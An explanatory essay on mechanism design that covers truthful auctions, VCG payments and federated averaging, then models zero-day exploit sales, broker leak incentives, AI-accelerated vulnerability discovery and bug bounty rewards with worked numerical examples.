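# Mechanism design for security and federated learning: incentives when participants compete or collaborate on shared systems

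## Mechanism design, exploit markets and federated learning: the basics

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested people, each with information the rule-maker lacks, to a result the rule-maker has chosen. It works back from the result to the rules, whereas game theory mostly takes the rules as fixed and predicts how people will play. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, Hurwicz thought of a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a rule known to everyone beforehand turns each possible set of messages into an outcome. Markets, auctions and elections are all mechanisms in this sense.

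Researchers have since applied the theory to computer security and machine learning. In security, people who find software flaws can sell or report them to buyers with opposite aims. In federated learning, organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. In both cases, someone has to decide who gets what and who pays, without knowing what each contribution cost or how good it is.

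### A second-price auction with three bids

Suppose a seller has one object, which is worth 90 to Ana, 70 to Ben and 40 to Cal. Each submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the object is worth to them, Ana wins and pays 70, for a net gain of 20.

Ana's best bid is 90, whatever Ben and Cal do. Her bid determines only whether she wins, because the price is the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is below 90, bidding 90 wins her the object for less than it is worth to her. Bidding lower wouldn't reduce the price and might lose her the object. If the highest rival bid is above 90, a bid of 90 loses, and bidding higher could only win her the object for more than it is worth to her. If the winner had to pay her own bid, Ana would want to bid just over Ben's 70, and she would have to guess what he was going to bid.

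This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Ana's 90 is her *type*, the information she has and the seller lacks. The auction is *strategy-proof* because reporting one's type truthfully is best whatever the others do. It is *individually rational* because a truthful bidder never does worse by joining than by staying out. Staying out yields zero here, but the payoff always needs stating because it differs in other settings. The outcome is *socially optimal* because it maximises the sum of everyone's benefits minus their costs, which here means that the object goes to the person who values it most. The price does not enter that sum, as it only moves money from Ana to the seller. If the seller counts as a participant, the auction is also *budget-balanced*, because the seller receives the 70 that Ana pays and the payments sum to zero.

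A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The three bidders are in one if they all bid truthfully. They are also in one if Ben bids 95 and the other two bid nothing. Ben wins and pays nothing, and to outbid him Ana would have to pay 95 for something worth 90 to her. She has no reason to change her bid, and neither does Cal, even though the object doesn't go to the person who values it most. Strategy-proofness is a much stronger guarantee than equilibrium, and the difference matters whenever a mechanism offers only equilibrium.

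The revelation principle explains why little is lost by studying only rules under which people tell the truth. In an equilibrium of any mechanism, a participant of type *t* sends some message. We can build a second mechanism that asks participants for their types and sends the corresponding messages on their behalf. Lying to the second mechanism has the same effect as sending another type's message in the first, which the participant could already have done but had no incentive to do. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium of the second mechanism, and it produces the same outcome.

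### What a truthful rule has to charge

The second-price rule is one case of a general formula, which comes from Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*. It applies when a single number describes each bidder's type. Hold the other bids fixed, and let $x(b)$ be the amount a bidder wins by bidding $b$. This could be a whole object, a fraction of one or a probability of getting it. A rule under which a zero bid wins nothing and pays nothing is strategy-proof exactly when it meets two conditions. First, $x(b)$ must not fall as $b$ rises. Second, the payment must be the bid times the amount won, minus the area under the allocation curve up to that bid:

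$$p(b) = b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\,dz$$

Ana wins nothing if she bids below 70 and the whole object if she bids above it. The area under her curve from 70 to 90 is 20, so she pays 90 − 20 = 70, as before.

The formula is more useful when a bidder can win part of the good. Suppose a bid below 20 wins nothing, a bid between 20 and 60 wins half, and a bid above 60 wins everything. Ana's area is ½ × 40 for the range from 20 to 60 plus 30 for the range from 60 to her bid of 90. That makes 50, so she pays 90 − 50 = 40. Equivalently, she pays for each half at the lowest bid that would have won it, which is half of 20 plus half of 60. Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) show the payment this way, as the area to the left of the curve. Now take a bidder whose valuation is 50. Bidding honestly wins half for a payment of 10, a gain of 15. Bidding 90 wins everything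 for 40, a gain of 10.

The first condition follows from comparing two types. A bidder with valuation $v$ must prefer her own result to that of a bidder with valuation $t$, and vice versa. Adding the inequalities for these two preferences cancels the payments and leaves $(v-t)\,(x(v)-x(t)) \ge 0$, so the bidder with the higher valuation cannot receive less. If an allocation rule breaks this condition, no choice of prices can satisfy both inequalities.

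### Virtual value, and the same rule for costs

A seller who wants the most money, and cares less about the best use of the object, needs one more idea. Suppose a bidder's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the seller is thinking of cutting a take-it-or-leave-it price from 70 to 69. The cut brings in buyers with valuations between 69 and 70, who turn up with a chance of 1 in 100 and pay about 70, so it gains roughly 0.70. It also gives away 1 to every buyer who would have paid 70 anyway. They turn up 30 times in 100, so it loses 0.30. The net gain is 0.40, or 40 for each extra sale. That 40 is the *virtual value* of a bidder whose valuation is 70: the valuation, less what the seller must leave to bidders with higher valuations because valuations are private. In general

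$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

where $F(v)$ is the probability that the valuation is at most $v$ and $f(v)$ is its density. With valuations spread evenly from 0 to 100 this comes to $2v - 100$. Ana's virtual value is 80, Ben's is 40 and Cal's is −20.

Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) shows that a bidder's expected payment equals the expected product of virtual value and amount won. So the seller maximises revenue by giving the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keeping it if every virtual value is negative. In the example, that means a minimum price of 50, however many people bid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports the same figure. Maximising revenue can lead to a socially suboptimal outcome. If Cal is the only bidder, the object stays unsold even though Cal values it at 40 and the seller, say, values it at nothing.

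The method works unmodified only if virtual value rises with valuation, as it does for most textbook distributions. Otherwise, the seller has to treat a range of types alike.

Buying works the same way in mirror image. Say a buyer wants one dataset, and three owners have private costs of 20, 50 and 80 for supplying theirs. Now the amount bought must not rise as the reported cost rises, and the payment is the reported cost times the amount sold, *plus* the area under the curve above that cost. The cheapest owner would still make the sale at any report up to 50, so the payment is 20 + 30 = 50. Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, prove this version. They also show that when a buyer takes data from the several cheapest owners, each of them receives the lowest cost among the owners left out. (This holds when virtual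 costs rise with costs.)

*Virtual cost*, $c + F(c)/f(c)$, is the counterpart of virtual value. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, virtual cost is $2c$. The buyer therefore treats an owner with a cost of 20 as costing 40, because a price high enough to bring in that owner also overpays every owner with a lower cost.

### The VCG rule and its budget

Myerson's formula needs types that fit in one number. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, does without that restriction. Participants report how much they value every possible outcome. The rule picks the outcome $o^*$ with the highest total, and each participant then pays for the harm their presence does to the others:

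$$p_i = \max_{o} \sum_{j \ne i} V_j(o) \; - \; \sum_{j \ne i} V_j(o^*)$$

The first term is the highest total value the others could have had without participant $i$, and the second is the total value they actually get. Without Ana, Ben would have had the object, which is worth 70 to him. Since the other two get nothing when she takes part, she pays 70 − 0 = 70. This is what she would pay in a second-price auction, which is VCG for one object.

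Truth-telling is best because a participant's own valuation minus the VCG payment equals the total for everybody, minus a term that the participant's report cannot affect. Each participant therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the true total, and a truthful report lets it do so. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, applied VCG and Myerson's formula to owners selling data. The two rules pay the owners the same amount when data exchange is unrestricted and the mechanism maximises social welfare.

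The payments may not cover the cost of the service. Suppose three firms would gain 50, 40 and 30 from a shared security service that costs 90 to build. The total gain is 120, so they should build it. Each firm pays for the loss its participation causes the other firms and the builder combined. Without the first firm, the remaining gains of 70 would not cover the cost, so nobody would build the service. With the first firm, the other firms and the builder together lose 20 (70 minus 90), so the first firm pays 20. By the same calculation, the second firm pays 10 and the third pays nothing. These payments total 30, so someone outside the group must provide the remaining 60.

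With other numbers, VCG can leave a surplus, which is nearly as much of a problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that sharing the surplus among the participants undermines their incentive to tell the truth. Throwing it away is wasteful.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, socially optimal and budget-balanced. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* gives the argument in two steps. If participants may have any valuations, a truthful rule that always picks the best outcome must belong to the VCG family, and no member of that family balances its budget.

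Green and Laffont's general result has exceptions. The auction with Ana, Ben and Cal achieves all three properties because the money goes to a seller with nothing private to report. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) points to certain job-ordering problems and some multi-object auctions where all three are also possible. In other cases, a designer has to give something up. One option is to require only that truth-telling be best *on average*, given what each participant expects of the others. Budgets can then balance at the best outcome, but some participants would rather stay out once they know their own type. Another option is to settle for Nash equilibrium, as *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) does. Its mechanism is budget-balanced and socially optimal at equilibrium, but it is not strategy-proof, so it does not contradict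 Green and Laffont.

### From a flaw to a sale, a report or a patch

A software flaw is usually in the code from the start, and the maker's own staff, an outside researcher or an attacker may later find it. The finder may then write an *exploit*, a working method of attacking the flaw. An exploit is called a *zero-day* as long as the software's maker does not know of the flaw.

One option for the finder is to report the flaw to the maker, perhaps through a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outside researchers for such reports. The maker's staff then *triage* the report, which means checking whether it is valid, judging how serious the flaw is and ranking it against everything else in the queue. If the report is valid, they pay the finder, write a patch and release it. Users who are slow to install the patch stay exposed, and attackers can now study it to learn what it fixed.

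The finder of a flaw can also tell nobody and exploit it, or sell it. Guo, Hata and Babar (2020), in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, divide the buyers into *defenders*, who want the flaw fixed, and *offenders*, who want to use it. Offenders can be police forces and national security agencies as well as criminals. Their example of a go-between is ZeroDium, a company that bought high-risk vulnerabilities and resold them mostly to governments. They also cite a price list, already old at the time, that ranged from 5,000–30,000 dollars for the cheapest exploits to 100,000–250,000 dollars for the most expensive.

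A seller can sell an exploit to an offender and then to a defender, but not in the reverse order, because a defender who has the details will fix the flaw and make the exploit worthless. Guo and colleagues design an auction around this conflict, in which offenders pay to delay the fix.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leave their owners. The standard method, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds, with a central *server* in charge:

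1. The server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, to the participants in that round.
2. Each participant trains the model for a few steps on its own data, which shifts the parameters.
3. Each sends back its *update*, meaning the change in the parameters. The raw data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more data, and adds the result to the model. Then the next round begins.

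For example, three hospitals might hold 600, 300 and 100 patient records. One parameter of their shared model starts the round at 2.0, and training changes it by +0.4 at the first hospital, −0.2 at the second and +1.0 at the third. The average change, weighted by number of records, is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, so the next round starts at 2.28.

In the basic method, the server receives three updates and three claimed record counts, but it does not verify whether the first hospital really used 600 records or whether those records were any good. A hospital may also add random noise to its update to protect patients' privacy, which makes the update less useful to everyone else.

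### What the two settings have in common

An exploit and a trained model are both information, which can be copied at almost no cost. One exploit can serve ten offenders at once, whereas Ana's object could serve only her. Scarcity therefore no longer forces buyers to compete, which changes the designer's problem. Information is also hard to show to buyers before a sale, because a buyer who sees the full details of an exploit already has it, but without them may be unable to tell whether it is new.

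Both settings also involve *externalities*, which are effects of one party's actions on others that its own costs and benefits do not reflect. A defender who fixes a flaw makes it worthless to every offender and protects other defenders who paid nothing. A hospital that adds good records improves the model for all the others, including any that compete with it for patients.

The rule-maker does not know what it costs a hospital to prepare its data, or what an exploit is worth to an intelligence agency. Hidden quality is harder to deal with than hidden cost. Myerson's formula elicits one private number from each participant and assumes that everyone can see what is being traded. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) study sellers whose costs and data quality are both hidden. The buyer judges quality from free samples, multiplies each seller's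 virtual cost by the variance it expects in that seller's data, and buys from the seller with the lowest result. This works only because the model assumes that sellers cannot cherry-pick their samples.

The settings differ in whether the good is *excludable*, meaning that its provider can withhold it from people who do not contribute. A model on a server is excludable because the server can withhold it, while a patch that goes out to every user is not. Alkarmi and colleagues treat the federated model as excludable, whereas some earlier work treated it as open to all. This choice matters a great deal for *free-riding*, which means enjoying what others contribute while contributing little or nothing.

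A version of their formula shows how much. Let a model trained on $s$ units of data be worth $1 - 1/(s+1)$ to a participant, and let each unit cost its contributor 0.03. Two participants have put in 3 units each, and a third is deciding whether to match them. If it does, it gets a model worth 0.90 and keeps 0.81 after costs of 0.09. If it contributes nothing and still gets the model, it keeps about 0.86, so it free-rides. If the server sends the model only to those who match, the third participant contributes, because training alone would leave it with at most about 0.68, using 5 units. Individual rationality in a federation is also judged against that 0.68, because an organisation that stays out still has its own data, whereas one that stays out of Ana's auction gets nothing.

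## Selling one exploit to buyers who want it fixed and buyers who want it kept secret

Guo and colleagues propose an auction for a single exploit that determines how long it stays secret. Time runs from 0, when the exploit is ready for sale, to 1, when it would lose its value anyway, perhaps because the software reaches its end of life. At some point in between, the seller tells a defender, who fixes the flaw at once. Offenders want this to happen later, while defenders want it sooner.

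Let $t_{end}$ be the moment the exploit stops working, and let $v_i(t)$ be what buyer $i$ gains per unit of time at time $t$. An offender gains by using the exploit and a defender by being safe from it. An offender who gets the details at time $t_i$ values the outcome at $\int_{t_i}^{t_{end}} v_i(t)\,dt$, and a defender values it at $\int_{t_{end}}^{1} v_i(t)\,dt$. Usually the only defender is the software's maker, but if there are several defenders, the same fix protects all of them.

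### What buyers learn before they bid

Offenders often have a stock of exploits, and one they already own is worth nothing to them. If the seller described only what the exploit can do, such as take full control of a certain operating system, offenders could base their bids on how likely it was to be new to them, but they would sometimes regret those bids. Guo and colleagues therefore require the seller to give offenders the full details before bidding, and call this property straight-forwardness.

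Defenders need less information before bidding than buyers who want the exploit kept secret. A zero-day is by definition new to the software's maker, so a description of its severity is enough for the maker to price it, and bug bounties already pay by severity. Defenders also must not learn more than that before they bid, because a maker with the details would fix the flaw and bid zero.

An offender who has the details can't get away with bidding zero, because the seller would tell the maker early and make the details worthless. Offenders therefore pay the seller to delay disclosure, and the defender's role is to make the threat of early disclosure possible.

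### Why one disclosure time is enough

Guo and colleagues prove that the seller gains nothing by letting different offenders in at different times if the mechanism must be strategy-proof, individually rational (with staying out worth zero) and straight-forward.

Any such mechanism can be changed to give every offender the details at time 0, while keeping all payments and $t_{end}$ the same. Offender $i$ then gains an extra $\int_0^{t_i} v_i(t)\,dt$. This gain doesn't depend on the type $i$ reports, because $i$ had to see the details before reporting, so $t_i$ could not have depended on the report. A truthful report is therefore still best. No offender is worse off, defenders are unaffected, and the seller collects the same money, so the designer only has to choose $t_{end}$.

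### The revenue-maximising rule and the Chrome example

Now suppose that $v_i(t) = \theta_i c_i(t)$, where everyone knows the pattern $c_i$ and only buyer $i$ knows the number $\theta_i$. Define the amount a buyer wins, $x_i$, as the integral of $c_i$ from 0 to $t_{end}$ for an offender, and from $t_{end}$ to 1 for a defender. Myerson's payment formula then applies as it stands. Expected revenue is again the expected sum of virtual value times amount won, so the seller picks the $t_{end}$ that maximises

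$$\sum_i \varphi_i(\theta_i)\,x_i(t_{end})$$

Unlike shares of a single object, these amounts need not add up to one, but searching over one variable is easy. A higher bid raises the bidder's virtual value and moves $t_{end}$ in the bidder's favour, so bidding more never reduces the amount won.

The paper's example has one offender and one defender, Google, bidding over a flaw in the Chrome browser. Its prices are old. A 2012 price list put Chrome exploits at 80,000–200,000 dollars for offensive buyers, and Google's bounty rules in 2015 offered 500–15,000 dollars for a serious one. In thousands of dollars, the offender's $\theta_1$ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 160 to 400. Its interest fades steadily, with $c_1(t) = 1 - t$, so the whole life of the exploit is worth $\theta_1/2$ to it. Google's $\theta_2$ lies between 0.5 and 15, and its interest is constant. The virtual values are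 $2\theta_1 - 400$ and $2\theta_2 - 15$, and the seller maximises

$$(2\theta_1 - 400)\left(t - \tfrac{t^2}{2}\right) + (2\theta_2 - 15)(1 - t)$$

For types 300 and 10, the virtual values are 200 and 5. Setting the derivative $200(1-t) - 5$ to zero gives $t = 0.975$.

The offender's share of the exploit's life is worth 149.9 to it. It would have won nothing with a type below 202.5, where its virtual value drops to Google's 5. The area under its allocation curve from 202.5 to 300 is 47.5, so it pays 149.9 − 47.5 = 102.4, or about $102,400, to keep the flaw open for nearly its whole life. Google gets the last 2.5% of the period, when the flaw is closed, and values that share at 0.25. The area under its curve is 0.031, so it pays 0.2188, or about $219.

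An offender of type 200 would get nothing against the same Google, because the seller would disclose the exploit at once. The seller would do this even though the offender values the exploit at 100,000 dollars and Google values the fix at 10,000, for the same reason that a seller sets a minimum price in an ordinary auction.

### Why VCG earns so little

VCG charges each buyer for the harm it does to the others. If the offender's type is 300 and Google's is 10, VCG sets disclosure at 0.967. The offender's presence costs Google 9.67 and Google's presence costs the offender 0.17, so the seller collects about 9.8. The offender would have paid far more, but VCG can never charge it more than the fix is worth to Google, which is at most 15.

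More demand makes this worse. If a second offender of type 300 joins, each can rely on the other to keep the exploit secret, so neither one's presence changes the outcome much and total revenue falls to about 170 dollars.

Guo and colleagues repair VCG with an *affine maximiser auction*. It gives each buyer $i$ a fixed weight $\mu_i$ and each outcome $o$ a fixed bonus $\lambda(o)$, and picks the outcome $o^*$ that maximises $\sum_i \mu_i V_i(o) + \lambda(o)$. Each buyer pays

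$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu_i}\left[\max_o\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j V_j(o) + \lambda(o)\Big) - \sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j V_j(o^*) - \lambda(o^*)\right]$$

VCG is the special case with all weights at 1 and no bonuses. Telling the truth is still a buyer's best strategy because bids can't affect the weights or the bonuses. Like VCG, the approach works when a buyer's type is a function of time.

In the Chrome example, the best weight for Google is 13, so a valuation of 10 counts as 130. With that weight alone, disclosure for types 300 and 10 moves forward to 0.567 and the offender pays 73.7. The extra term lets the seller disclose at the very start with some probability, and adds a bonus of up to 31 to those outcomes. An offender who wants to rule out disclosure at the start must outbid the bonus as well, so its payment rises to 104.7.

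Guo and colleagues report these expected revenues over all possible types:

| Rule | Expected revenue (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 79.20 |
| Affine maximiser auction, tuned | 63.53 |
| The same without the extra term | 52.63 |
| VCG | 7.667 |

The top figure must be too low. Every offender in the example values the exploit at 80 or more, so a flat price of 80 would always sell and earn 80. A flat price of 100 would sell five times in six and earn 83.3 on average. Applying the optimal rule to the paper's distributions gives about 83.7. The tuned auction therefore earns about 76% of the optimum, much less than either flat price.

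### How close a flat price comes

In the follow-up paper, *Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming*, Guo, Hata and Babar (2020) explain why naming a price works so well. They split any mechanism's revenue into what the offender pays and what the defender pays. Neither part can exceed the most a seller could get from that buyer alone. When each buyer's type is a single number and virtual value rises with type, the best way to sell to one buyer is a take-it-or-leave-it price for the exploit's whole life.

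Their example spreads the offender's valuation evenly from 0 to 200 and the defender's from 0 to 15. A price of 100 to the offender sells half the time and earns 50. A price of 7.5 to the defender earns 3.75. No mechanism can therefore earn more than 53.75, and the flat price to the offender already gets 50 of that. (One formula in the paper would halve the defender's valuations, which would lower the ceiling to 51.9.)

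The paper also offers a better way to tune affine maximiser auctions. The method allows only eleven disclosure times and starts from VCG. It assumes that a small change in the weights and bonuses won't change the outcome for most combinations of types, which makes revenue roughly linear in those numbers. A linear program can then find the best nearby auction, and the process repeats from there. This raised revenue from VCG's 6.9 to 50.6. Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, later got 50.31 with a neural network and 47.67 with an evolutionary search, against a calculated optimum of 50.55. The 50.6 is slightly above that optimum, which must be due to estimation error. The optimum earns only about $500 more than a flat price, so these methods can add little revenue beyond what a flat price earns.

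Tuning matters more when defenders may be willing to pay a lot. When the defender's valuation could be as high as 150, the linear program's revenue was 57.9, against an upper bound of 87.5. That bound is loose because the seller can't keep an exploit secret for one buyer and have it fixed for the other over the same period. If the defender's benefit is constant over time, the optimal rule yields revenue of about 61.

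When defenders bid little, then, the best auction is hardly better than telling the offender to pay 100,000 dollars or Google hears about it.

### What exploits sell for now

Brokers now offer much more for exploits than they did in 2012. *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, from the security company TrendAI, collects public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers 2–3 million dollars for a full Chrome chain, which is several exploits linked together to take over a device. That is at least ten times the top of the 2012 range, although the older figure may not describe the same product. Crowdfense offers 5–7 million dollars for iPhone chains that need no action from the victim. SecurityWeek reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from 200,000 to 20 million dollars.

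*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades price evidence by its source and counts a broker's public price list as an offer, not a sale. This is sensible because a broker can advertise a huge price and pay nothing if nobody supplies the exploit. Reports differ even on the price of the best-known purchase, the FBI's 2016 purchase of a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Segal's *Using Incentives to Shape the Zero-Day Market* repeats the reported figure of over 1.3 million dollars, while *Confirmed Historical Prices* uses a later newspaper report of 900,000 dollars.

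The buyer also pays much more than the finder gets. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) quotes a former White House cyber official who said that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that a customer might end up paying $750,000 to $1 million for it. There may be several middlemen between the researcher and the customer.

Buyers who want exploits kept secret still offer more than buyers who want them fixed. According to the news site ForkLog, Google's record bounty was $605,000, for a chain of five Android bugs in 2022, while the exploit broker Crowdfense now offers up to $5 million for Android exploits.

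### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes an exploit remains usable until the seller discloses it or it expires. In practice, someone else may find the same flaw. DeSombre Bernsen reports that these *bug collisions* are increasingly common because a few large companies make most of the world's software and everybody searches the same products. She relies on about thirty interviews, many with people she knows from the industry, so her report is better evidence of what traders believe than of how often collisions happen.

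Collisions also make resale hard to detect. If a second buyer has the same exploit, the seller can blame independent discovery, and the first buyer can't check. Sellers have the same problem with middlemen, who may sell one bug to several governments. Codekeeper's *Chrome Zero-Day Exploit Spread to Four Spy Groups Within Days*, a second-hand account of work by the security firm Proofpoint, describes four groups using one exploit kit from late August 2026. They might have shared it or had a common supplier, and outsiders can't easily tell which. In the model, an offender's valuation covers only its own use of the exploit, not the income from reselling it, and each resale makes discovery more likely for everyone else.

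Strategy-proofness protects the seller against a buyer who lies alone, but not against a group of buyers who agree on their bids. DeSombre Bernsen thinks the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) probably share exploits with one another. If they do, they could presumably coordinate their bids too.

Patches take time to write and install, which weakens the threat. If users need a tenth of the exploit's life to protect themselves, an offender of type 300 can bid nothing and still get $28,500 worth of use. The offender also has to believe that the seller will keep the exploit secret. After the offender pays $102,400, the seller could still collect a bounty from Google, and the offender would probably be unable to sue.

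Perhaps for these reasons, sellers don't seem to show offenders their exploits before payment. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), d'Antoine, the head of an offensive-security research firm, writes that customers generally can't inspect an exploit until they have bought it. Some governments instead pay a flat yearly fee for everything a firm finds, according to DeSombre Bernsen. This spreads the risk that any one exploit doesn't work, is a duplicate or will soon stop working.

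### A broker that gains by leaking

A broker can harm users even if it sells only to defenders. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a commercial broker with a public body modelled on the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). The broker pays finders and warns only its paying subscribers, while the public body warns everyone without paying finders or charging users. In both cases, a well-meaning finder and a hacker race to discover a single flaw.

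The broker has an incentive to leak the flaw because leaking makes a subscription more valuable. Suppose the finder has a 40% chance of discovering the flaw during the software's life and the hacker has a 30% chance, each at a random time. The finder discovers it first with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.34. If the broker handles the flaw responsibly, a subscription prevents an attack only when the hacker would have found the flaw later, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.06. If the broker protects its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, hackers attack everybody else, so a subscription prevents an attack with probability 0.34 and is worth more than five times as much.

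Under the paper's assumptions, the broker sets a price that only a third of users accept, whether or not it leaks the exploit. For the other two-thirds, a leak raises the chance of an attack from 0.30 to 0.58.

Kannan and Telang find that an unregulated broker almost always leaves users worse off than CERT does. This can be true even if nobody reports anything to CERT. CERT then has no effect, so users are better off with no market. Banning leaks helps, but a regulated broker is better for users than CERT only if volunteers rarely find flaws. When voluntary reports are scarce, the best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays finders and warns everyone for free. The payment makes the finder search harder, and the hacker searches less because he is less likely to find a flaw first.

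The model is theoretical, with a monopoly broker and formulas chosen partly because they can be solved. But the incentive to leak doesn't depend much on those choices, because it requires only a broker whose service is worth more when outsiders are in danger. Guo and colleagues' seller profits by keeping the exploit secret, while Kannan and Telang's broker profits by leaking information, but in both cases the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

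### Who pays for the delay

The main objection to a revenue-maximising exploit market is that the seller profits from leaving users exposed. The Chrome example counts users only through Google's bid, which is based on Google's bounty rates, and those rates don't measure the harm to people who use Chrome. Suppose a full period of exposure costs three million users ten cents each, or 300,000 dollars in total. The socially optimal choice against an offender of type 300 is then to disclose immediately, but the auction sells that offender 97.5% of the period.

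Even that calculation favors offenders, because it adds their gains to the total in full, whether the offender is a police force tracking a murderer or a gang planning a theft.

Defenders of the exploit trade have police buyers in mind. According to Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch*, the US government keeps some flaws secret when it judges that their use in the national interest outweighs the risk of someone else exploiting them. Agencies make that case in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a review that began in 2010. President Obama made disclosure the default in 2014, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, which also argues that the National Security Agency almost certainly should have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about flaws it held in their products. DeSombre Bernsen wants a government-sponsored broker to simplify purchases and cut out middlemen,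 mainly so that the United States can compete with China.

Others propose that the government buy flaws in order to fix them. Segal, in *New Cyber Brief*, describes a proposal to corner the market by buying every known zero-day and disclosing the vast majority. In Guo and colleagues' model, the government would be a defender with a very large type, and a flaw would be disclosed at the start whenever the government outbid the offenders. The closest theoretical support is Kannan and Telang's model of a publicly funded body, but nobody in that model bids to keep the flaw secret. Buying every flaw could be expensive. ForkLog reports that Google paid about 17 million dollars in bounties in 2025, which would buy two or three of the top phone exploit chains at Crowdfense's prices. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told CyberScoop that the government would do better to find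 flaws itself and report them.

Banning the exploit trade looks harder than outbidding its buyers. The Internet Governance Project points out that exploits are invisible, that both sides of a deal want secrecy, and that a ban could also restrict legitimate security research. Operation Zero sells only to Russian clients, so an American law would have little effect on it. Reason's *The Economics of Software-Vulnerability Sales* argues for making lawful sales easier, because well-meaning finders struggle to reach buyers or learn what their work is worth. Easier sales would help finders but do little for users if the lawful buyer also leaves the flaw unfixed.

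Much of this disagreement depends on how often other people would find the same flaw. If they almost never would, a government that keeps it secret exposes users mainly to its own operations and to the risk that the exploit is stolen. The case for secrecy weakens as rediscovery becomes more likely, because users are then also exposed to attacks by anyone else who finds the flaw, and paying for disclosure helps protect them from those attacks.

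### What AI-driven discovery changes

Finding vulnerabilities has become much easier. In early 2025, DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that an exploit for a widely used product could take six to eighteen months of full-time work. By August 2026, d'Antoine described a market full of flaws found by AI, with reported vulnerabilities up steeply in almost every major operating system and popular application. She cautions that many of these flaws will never lead to a useful exploit.

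d'Antoine calls the new product a *half-day*. It is an exploit the software's maker doesn't know about yet, in software that AI models search so heavily that someone else will probably find it soon. She thinks it is worth as much as any other zero-day, but only briefly. She sells offensive research, so she benefits if customers buy quickly and keep human researchers on contract, and she gives no measured lifetimes or prices. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) also argues that AI is shortening the time during which a flaw is profitable. OODA Loop's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* gives the most dramatic figure, but it describes how fast attackers can exploit a flaw, not how long a secret flaw stays secret.

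The effect on prices is unclear. Crowdfense's price list dates from 2024, before most of this happened. A shorter life should make each exploit cheaper, but buyers will need replacements more often, so they may spend more in total.

Guo and colleagues' model can partly account for this. Suppose the software's maker may independently find the flaw at any moment, at a constant rate, with an average wait of one fifth of the exploit's original life. The offender's pattern $c_1(t)$ becomes $(1-t)e^{-5t}$, and the whole exploit is worth 48,000 dollars to an offender of type 300, down from 150,000. The best flat price falls from 100,000 dollars to 32,000, and expected revenue from 83,000 to 27,000, because offenders will pay less to keep the flaw from Google when Google is likely to find it soon anyway.

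This auction works only if everyone agrees on how quickly others will discover the flaw. A seller who found it with a widely available AI model knows that others can repeat the search, and has a strong incentive to hide this. The discovery rate is then a second quantity hidden from the buyer, and the auction does not require the seller to report it.

AI also undermines the assumption that it is safe to tell defenders how severe a flaw is. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody can work out how an exploit functions from a description of what it achieves. A maker that learns someone is selling a way to take over its browser can now use its own models to search for the flaw. If the search succeeds, the maker can fix the flaw without paying the seller, and the offenders lose time with the exploit that they had paid for.

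## Setting rewards for outside researchers who report bugs

A vendor that runs a bug bounty doesn't know how skilled the researchers are or how hard they are looking. It pays only the first person to report a given flaw. Attackers are searching the same software, and the vendor wants researchers to find flaws first. Since it can't reward effort directly, its main instrument is the amount it pays for a valid report.

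### A reward that rises until someone claims it

In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed that a vendor could find the right price by offering a small reward for the next new flaw, raising it steadily until someone claims it, and then resetting it. Ozment (2004) pointed out in *Bug Auctions* that this is a Dutch auction in reverse, because the price rises until a seller accepts it rather than falling until a buyer does.

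In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $250 when the product goes on sale and grows by a dollar an hour, reaching $1,018 after 32 days without a report. (Ozment writes "a dollar a day", but that total requires an hourly increase.) The vendor can then advertise that breaking its product costs at least $1,018, since anyone who could do it for less would presumably have claimed the reward. Customers otherwise struggle to tell secure software from insecure software, which makes it hard for vendors to charge more for security.

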